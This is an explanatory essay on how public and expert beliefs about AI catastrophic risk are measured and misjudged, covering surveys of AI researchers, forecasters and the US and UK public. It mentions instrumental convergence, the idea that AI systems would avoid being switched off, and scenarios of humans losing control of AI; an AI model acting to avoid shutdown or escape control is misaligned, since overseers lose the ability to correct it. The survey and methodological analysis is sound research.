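# Perceived and actual opinion on AI risk among researchers and the public

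## What it means to misjudge expert opinion, and how the error is measured

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on beliefs about what other people think, especially experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a debate in which some people expected machines to surpass humans within decades, at great risk, and others dismissed the idea as science fiction. To find out how opinion was actually distributed, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Other teams have since run larger surveys, and researchers can now compare what people believe about expert opinion with what the experts answered.

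Beliefs about what AI researchers think can differ widely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By contrast, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which presents a survey by a British research programme, reports that human extinction is not what worries AI researchers and that only 3% named it as their main worry.

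Both claims may be true. Coxon was speaking of staff at a few companies, and RAI UK of researchers more widely. A person who thinks that AI *could* kill everyone need only give the event a probability above zero, such as 1%. Naming extinction as one's main worry is a much stronger statement, and a researcher who puts the risk at 10% may still worry more about disinformation. To check claims like these, we need to know who the experts were, which question they answered, and how their answers were reduced to one figure.

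### What "AI risk" means in the surveys

AI risk here means a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, not harms such as biased hiring software or lost jobs, but its exact definition varies. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population. In conversation, people use the shorthand p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss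 of control over society.

These are different events. If an AI-designed epidemic killed a fifth of humanity and the rest recovered, that would be a catastrophe by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not by the one Grace and colleagues used. A permanent takeover that killed no one would meet Grace and colleagues' definition but not the Institute's. The time limits also differ. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who publicly backed Coxon, put the risk at more than 10% within the next ten years. Grace and colleagues set a limit of 100 years in one version of their question and no limit in the other two.

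People's estimates of the same risk can change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds.

The *concerned* side puts a substantial probability on an AI catastrophe, while the *sceptical* side thinks the probability is negligible or the whole subject is a distraction. Hubinger is on the concerned side. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is on the sceptical side. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates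 Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. No agreed threshold separates the two sides, and many researchers are somewhere in between.

A person's own view of the risk, such as "AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity", is a *first-order belief*. Their view of what others think about it, such as "most AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more", is a *second-order belief*. A person can be right about one and wrong about the other. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that Coxon was well placed to report what many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but argues that they are mistaken. It is easy today to measure whether people misjudge the experts, but not whether they misjudge AI.

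### Ten researchers, several true summaries

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent.

| Summary | Result | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle of the ranked answers) | 5% | The typical expert sees a one-in-twenty risk |
| Mean (the sum divided by ten) | 16.2% | Experts put the risk at about one in six |
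| Share who say 10% or more | 4 in 10 | Four in ten experts see a serious risk |
| Share who say 1% or less | 4 in 10 | Four in ten experts see almost no risk |

Every row is correct, but each gives a different impression of the group. The mean is far above the median because a few high answers raise it. Without the researcher who answered 70%, the mean falls to 10.2%, while the median stays at 5%.

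Even the phrase "most experts" can be ambiguous. A concerned writer can say that most experts see a real chance of catastrophe, because six of the ten give at least 5%, while a sceptical writer can say that most think it unlikely, because six give less than 10%. The two researchers who answered 5% belong to both majorities. Writers therefore have to state which summary of expert opinion they are using. The ten answers are invented, but their median and mean match those that Grace and colleagues obtained from 1,321 researchers.

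### Perception error

To measure how badly someone misjudges a group, one needs an estimate from that person and a measured value from the group:

perception error = estimated value − measured value

Of the ten researchers, 40% said 10% or more. A reader who guesses 70% for this share has a perception error of +30 percentage points, and a reader who guesses 20% has an error of −20. The estimate and the measurement must refer to the same statistic. Someone who says "about 16%" when estimating the mean is almost exactly right, but comparing that estimate with the median would show an error of +11 points.

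A positive error means that the reader overestimates how common concern is, and a negative error means that the reader underestimates it, so learning the true figure would move the two readers' beliefs in opposite directions. Positive and negative errors can also cancel out in an average. If half of an audience errs by +30 and half by −30, the average error is zero although nobody is close, and this would not show in a study that reports only the average. The sign also depends on how the quantity is phrased. The reader who thinks that 70% of the researchers said 10% or more must think that 30% said less. The true figure for that group is 60%, so the error of +30 becomes −30.

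When the experts' true median estimate is small, people are likely to overestimate it on average even if they guess at random. If the median is 5%, a guess can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high.

On other subjects, errors about other people's opinions and characteristics tend to fall on one side of the truth. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers on topics such as politics, income, gender and immigration. It counted a guess as correct if it lay within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this lenient standard, more than half the respondents were correct on only a fifth of the beliefs. In about 80% of cases, the people on one side of the truth outnumbered those on the other by at least half. In the United States, people who overestimated the share of immigrants outnumbered those who underestimated it by more than eleven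 to one. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors, which were no less common where researchers paid respondents for accuracy. But journals may prefer papers that find misperceptions, as Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge, and we can't infer from these figures which way people misjudge others' opinions on AI.

The measured value may also be wrong, because for opinions it is only what members of the group say they think. Bursztyn and Yang note that where a view carries a stigma, people's answers about others may be nearer the truth than their answers about themselves. Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears about AI in the press. If researchers did the same in surveys, measured concern would be too low, and a reader who guessed the true level would appear to have overestimated it. Anonymity should reduce this problem but cannot rule it out.

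Few surveys collect the estimate, which requires a *meta-question* asking respondents to predict how the other respondents will answer. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers a similar question: how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. But the possible answers ranged from "not much" to "a lot", so the error can't be calculated by subtraction.

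### Names for the common patterns

The *false-consensus effect* occurs when people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Suppose the four researchers who answered 10% or more guess that 55% of the group did so, while the other six guess 30%. The average guess is 40%, which is correct, but both subgroups have overestimated their own share of the group.

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group have the same wrong idea of what the group thinks. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early study of White fraternity members in the United States. Most of them privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities but voted to exclude them because they believed they were outnumbered. Among the ten researchers, pluralistic ignorance would mean that everyone guesses, say, 20% when the answer is 40%.

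False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur together. As *A century of pluralistic ignorance* explains, false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the average estimate and the truth. Suppose four of ten researchers are concerned about AI risk. If those four guessed that 30% of the group was concerned and the other six guessed 15%, all ten would be too low, but the concerned researchers would still give the higher estimate. To tell the two patterns apart, a study has to record each respondent's own view as well as their estimate.

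The *hostile-media effect* is the tendency of opposed partisans to each judge the same news coverage as biased against their side. For example, a viewer who is concerned about AI risk and one who is sceptical of it might watch the same interview with Coxon and both complain that it favoured the other side. The effect matters here because people often get their idea of what others think from the news.

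*False polarization* means overestimating how far apart two sides are. In the example, the four highest answers average 37.5% and the four lowest average 0.5%, a gap of 37 points. Someone who imagines one side at 90% and the other at zero overestimates the gap by 53 points.

### Who counts as an expert

We do not know whose opinion on AI risk to measure, although all of this assumes that we do. The question involves how AI systems work, how institutions respond to danger, how conflicts unfold, and how well anyone can forecast unprecedented events. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Marcus similarly objects that laboratory staff have shown little understanding of how a war between humans and machines would go. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists covering Coxon's claims assumed that the people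 who make the technology must know best.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the least concerned AI professionals were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety research. People concerned about AI risk could therefore argue that many machine-learning researchers are not experts on the question. A sceptic could answer that people become safety researchers because they are already worried, so counting how many of them are worried proves little. Each argument has some merit, and surveys cannot show which is right.

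Surveys differ in whom they include in the *expert pool*, the group whose opinion counts as expert. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is broader. The 277 experts in its Wave 2 (2025) comprised 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so economists and think-tank staff made up more than half. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and reports their answers separately.

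Another approach is to treat people as experts only in their own specialty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of only the risks they knew professionally, then each chose three top concerns from the full list of 24. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings.

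Field's survey shows how much an average can depend on who is sampled. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and only about a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The overall average was 3.13, slightly on the agreeing side of the midpoint, but academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. A sample split evenly between these two groups would have averaged 2.42, on the disagreeing side.

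Answers can differ even more outside the expert samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, but the Harvard survey also took place more than two years later and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in.

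Newspapers and websites often print lists of famous names in place of a survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces one in which eleven people's estimates range from under 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Ten of the eleven give 10% or more, compared with between 38% and 51% of the conference and journal authors, depending on the question. The list includes Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and it is not a random sample of any group.

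## What surveys of AI researchers find

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has tried to replace such lists with a proper sample by surveying researchers who had published AI papers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are still often cited for what AI researchers think about extinction, although they are three years old and some researchers object to the questions.

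### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, and 15% of those contacted took part.

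Almost all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the question on long-run impact, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

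| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact: an "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General: "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year: "future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

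The median estimate of extinction risk was 10% when the question specified loss of control of AI, and 5% for the other wordings. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from loss of control is one form of extinction from AI advances and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The same thing happened in 2022, when the mean was 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 10% is therefore accurate only for the loss-of-control wording.

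The long-run impact question had the lowest mean, even though respondents were told to assume that very powerful AI will exist. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the highest answers.

Individual answers varied widely. On the general question, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, which was larger than the mean. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In the whole sample, 58% gave it at least that chance.

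The median probability researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% between the last two. Expectations about the speed of progress changed much more. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047.

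The risk figures may have changed since the 2023 survey. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the general question to 241 language models, still uses the 2023 survey as its human benchmark. Opinion in other fields has been shifting quickly. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, said that many respondents had revised their predictions within a few months.

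Grace and colleagues also asked 671 researchers to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 16% said "not much" or "hardly at all". These answers are consistent with a median risk estimate of 5%, since a researcher can take the danger seriously and still think the public worries about it for the wrong reasons. In the same group, 56% thought they differed from the typical AI researcher by at least "a moderate amount" on when machines would outperform humans.

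### Do the questions and the sample exaggerate the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and argued that asking questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

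If he is right, the wording could distort the results by suggesting a danger that respondents would not have thought of on their own. It could also discourage sceptics like Dietterich from answering, so their low estimates would be missing.

Grace responds to the criticism that the survey put the idea of extinction in respondents' minds by pointing to the order of the questions. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Comparing the different wordings is a further check, but all four mention human extinction, so the comparison cannot show what researchers would have said if nobody had mentioned it.

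Respondents might also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In the experiment with college graduates, the people who gave tiny estimates had first seen examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and they answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would react as strongly. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% really means one in a million, but weaker reasons to doubt that it means 1% or 2%. Only an experiment that gave AI researchers both formats would settle how much the format affects their answers.

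Missing answers are harder to deal with, because 85% of the people contacted did not respond. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and a further 5% had skipped the direct questions, the median would still be 5%. Worried specialists do not seem to have pushed it up either. Only 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, and the median was also 5% among those who had given it little or very little thought.

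Surveys can also miss sceptics who refuse to take part. In 2024, Grace provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected the survey to have, such as calls to slow AI down. From this, Grace suggests that opinion could account for about 10% of refusals, but suspects the true share is lower.

As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that everyone who refuses because of their opinions puts the risk of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that all other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If these sceptics are 10% of non-respondents, the share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 5% or more falls from 58% to 53%, and the median stays at 5%. If they are more than about 16%, the median drops below 5%. Two of the twelve replies, or 17%, were such refusals, but twelve replies are far too few to tell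 10% from 17%. A modest number of refusals could therefore pull the median below 5%, though not to zero.

Some of the response bias also lowers the survey's estimates of the risk. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they gave higher estimates. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited.

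Critics also suspect that AI Impacts might favour results that please the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, and that much of the funding went to respondents to reduce bias. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online, where readers can check them.

Grace concedes that the direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and Grace thinks the share for extinction itself may be low. A journalist who reports "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstates what the researchers said.

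### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report answers from more than 4,000 researchers to an open question that did not mention extinction, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% prioritised existential risk. RAI UK publicised this figure.

The team wanted to know whether the few powerful people who dominate public debate represent the field. They suspected that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the variety of scientists' views. The answers are older than the paper, as Tech Brew (2025) reported results, apparently from the same survey, in April 2025.

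Non-response is a problem for this survey too. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey. It also says the team did not clearly explain how it chose whom to invite and seems to have left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a competing survey. Still, anyone who dismisses the 2023 survey because of its response rate should be at least as wary of this one.

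But the two surveys are compatible. The researchers in the AI Impacts sample also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern. If asked to name just one worry, few of these researchers would probably have chosen extinction, even though about half put its probability at 10% or more.

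People can worry more about a likely harm than an unlikely catastrophe, and their top concerns also depend on the period they are asked about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts chose their top concerns for 2025–2030, so someone who expects dangerous AI only in the 2040s would have little reason to include it.

Allowing only one answer also means that the average share for each answer falls as the number of options rises. If people chose evenly among the 24 risks in that study, each would get about 4%. A figure of 3% would be low with only a few options, but ordinary with dozens.

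O'Donovan and colleagues' result is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it does not show that the other 97% think the risk is negligible. The AI Impacts result shows that some researchers take extinction seriously, but not that researchers worry about it a lot.

A person can overestimate the share of AI researchers who name existential risk as their main worry while underestimating the share who put its probability at 10% or more. Suppose someone guesses 20% for both. The first guess is 17 points too high and the second is 27 points too low. Whether this person appears to overestimate or underestimate researchers' concern therefore depends on which question a study uses.

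### Safety specialists, forecasters and security practitioners

In Field's survey of AI professionals, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Respondents were not asked for a probability or their main worry, and even a researcher who puts the risk at 1% might agree with that statement. Respondents also leaned slightly towards the view that people overstate these risks.

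Many of the surveyed researchers knew little of the theory behind concerns about AI risk. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Learning about it might not change the minds of those who hadn't heard of it.

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed participants. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, five times the conference authors' median on the general question.

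Part of the gap may reflect the two years of rapid AI progress between the surveys, but who was surveyed probably matters more. Self-selection is a more likely explanation for the high figures than familiarity alone, since conference authors who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates than their colleagues.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity depends on the speed of AI progress. The experts' forecasts were about five times as high in a scenario of rapid progress as in a slow one. In the rapid scenario, they attributed roughly two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters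 would prompt protective laws before one on that scale occurred.

Two experts can agree about how dangerous AI would be under slow and rapid progress and still give different overall estimates of the risk. Suppose both put the risk at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and treat these as the only two possibilities. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance gets a total risk of 1.8%, while one who gives it an 80% chance gets 4.2%. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, but a survey that recorded just their totals would make it look as if they disagreed about how dangerous AI would be in each case.

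The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, not how likely they thought rapid progress was. The average answer was 23%. The institute, which specialises in forecasting, at first reported this prediction of the panel's opinion as the probability of the rapid scenario, and corrected the wording after a critic objected. If every expert expected a borderline outcome that 23% of the panel would call rapid, the average answer would be 23% even if none of them expected to call it rapid themselves.

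In an IST survey, 61% of national security practitioners judged that the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed their own cut-off for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. Because respondents used their own cut-offs, this figure doesn't measure how high they thought the risk was, and it can't be compared with the conference authors' percentages.

### Whether to slow down

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided over how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current speed and 38% a faster one.

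Researchers agreed far more about safety research. In 2023, 70% thought society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Many evidently wanted more work on the risks without wanting AI to slow down.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Compared with the 35% found in 2023, this looks like a large shift, and three years of rapid progress could well have caused one.

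Some of the difference may come from the questions. The 2023 question concerned AI progress of every kind, and a researcher might want to hold back the most advanced systems while welcoming faster progress in, say, medical imaging. Respondents also said what would make them optimistic, not what anyone should do, and they could not choose stopping. The mix of respondents matters too, because a sample with more safety researchers would probably favour slowing down even if nobody had changed their mind.

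The phrase "slowing or stopping" also groups together people who want different things, so a reader told that most researchers want to "slow or stop" AI can't tell how many want to stop it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Field's survey separated these views by offering four positions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking: never build it, build it "eventually, but not soon", build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. Someone who chose "eventually, but not soon" might support slowing down but oppose a permanent ban.

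### What depends on the pool and the wording

Surveys of conference authors have found low but nonzero median estimates of the risk. The lowest is a 2% probability of an extremely bad outcome, from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that Grace and colleagues summarise. Of 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, 524 took part. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when it used the same five outcomes, and 10% when it asked about loss of control.

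Most of these researchers are also hopeful about AI in general. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up, close to the 68% of conference authors who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Support for taking the risks seriously is just as widespread, whether the question is about research priorities or what should concern AI researchers.

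Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who answers. Safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25%, and in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* the median answer from the Harvard audience fell between 40% and 60%. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100.

Wording matters most when a survey reports how many people pass some threshold. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the share of researchers who gave a probability of 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. Answers to yes-or-no questions also depend on wording. In 2022, 36% of natural language processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war, but "plausible" may mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another.

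These differences make small errors in perception hard to detect. Guesses that 40% or 50% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more are each within about a point of one of the 2023 results, while guesses of 10% or 90% are far from all of them. For the median risk estimate, any guess from 2% to 10% is close to the result of some survey of conference authors. A guess of 30% is too high for all of those surveys, but only 5 points too high for the safety leaders.

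## What polls of the public find

Claims about what "most people" think of AI are in one respect easier to check than claims about experts, because pollsters can sample all adults and don't have to decide who counts as an expert. But the wording of the question matters just as much. The share of Americans who want to pause or stop AI development ranges from 30% to nearly two thirds, depending on how pollsters ask.

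### The United States in autumn 2026

In the weeks before the latest polls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he did so soon after Coxon left the company, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

Within days, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults online, for Politico, about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's title overstates the result, because only 37% chose one of the two strongest answers. "Moderate" is also vague,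 and some of the AI researchers who put the risk at 5% might have chosen that word too.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Because the question made people choose, more than 33% may worry about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans do.

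*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September.

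Seven months earlier, before the September warnings, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported almost the same figure, 63%. The two polls can't show whether opinion changed, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly".

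Polls that repeat the same question are a better test of whether opinion has changed. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Quinnipiac asked again in September and got 53%. Opinion on this question had therefore become more negative before the extinction warnings, which hardly changed it. Semafor reported that Bentley University and Gallup also found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% over the past year.

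### Slow down, pause or stop

CBS News summed up its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results fit that description. Given four options, 47% of respondents thought companies should slow the development of powerful AI, and 30% thought they should stop until its safety can be evaluated.

In a Politico poll that offered a simpler choice, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for the benefits. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

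Growing worry can't explain these differences, because the highest figure comes from the oldest poll. The answer options probably matter more. If a poll offers no middle option, people who want AI to slow down have to choose between pausing and continuing. Asking only whether they support a pause makes agreement easier still, particularly if the pause lasts "until safety is proven", a condition few people would object to. Overall, most Americans want slower development and many would accept a pause, but a minority choose stopping when slowing down is also an option.

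Leaving out the middle option can also make support for faster development look larger. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. That 23% is almost three times the 8% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. People who were content with the current pace had to choose one of the two answers in the Axios poll, and some evidently chose speed. Support for speed was no higher in a Fox News poll that mentioned foreign competition, in which two in ten voters favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

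### Democrats and Republicans

Concern about AI is more common among Democrats, but the size of the gap depends on the question. YouGov (2026) found a small gap in a poll of 29 May to 1 June that asked about the pace of AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a September poll that asked how serious the risks are.

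| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 points |
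| Development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 points |

The parties' views may have diverged over the summer. President Trump opposed a slowdown and dismissed the warnings about extinction, and some Republicans could have followed him. But the first two rows come from different pollsters, so we can't be sure. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain", which suggests that the most alarmed people are not mainly on one side.

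The partisan gaps on AI are small by American standards. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" particularly striking when almost every other issue divides the parties. Voters do not strongly associate AI with either party. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither.

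The direction of the partisan gap may also be recent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Someone can trust AI to serve the public and still think it is developing too fast, but people who formed their impression of the parties in 2024 might now be wrong about which is more concerned about AI.

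### Why a frightened majority may not put AI first

Differences between pollsters make it hard to isolate the effect of wording, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked the same people several kinds of question. It surveyed 2,407 US adults online on 2–3 June 2023 and adjusted the results to represent the US adult population. The survey was a response to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

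About 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. 68% said they worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

As with the ten researchers, campaigners and sceptics could each correctly quote the figure that suits them. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution instead, and warns that respondents may not understand exactly what their percentages imply.

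Polls that offer worded answers instead of percentages can give yet another impression. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". That seems much less worried than a median of 15%, although a different time limit in the question could explain part of the difference.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters and fewer than the 25% who named asteroids and other cosmic events.

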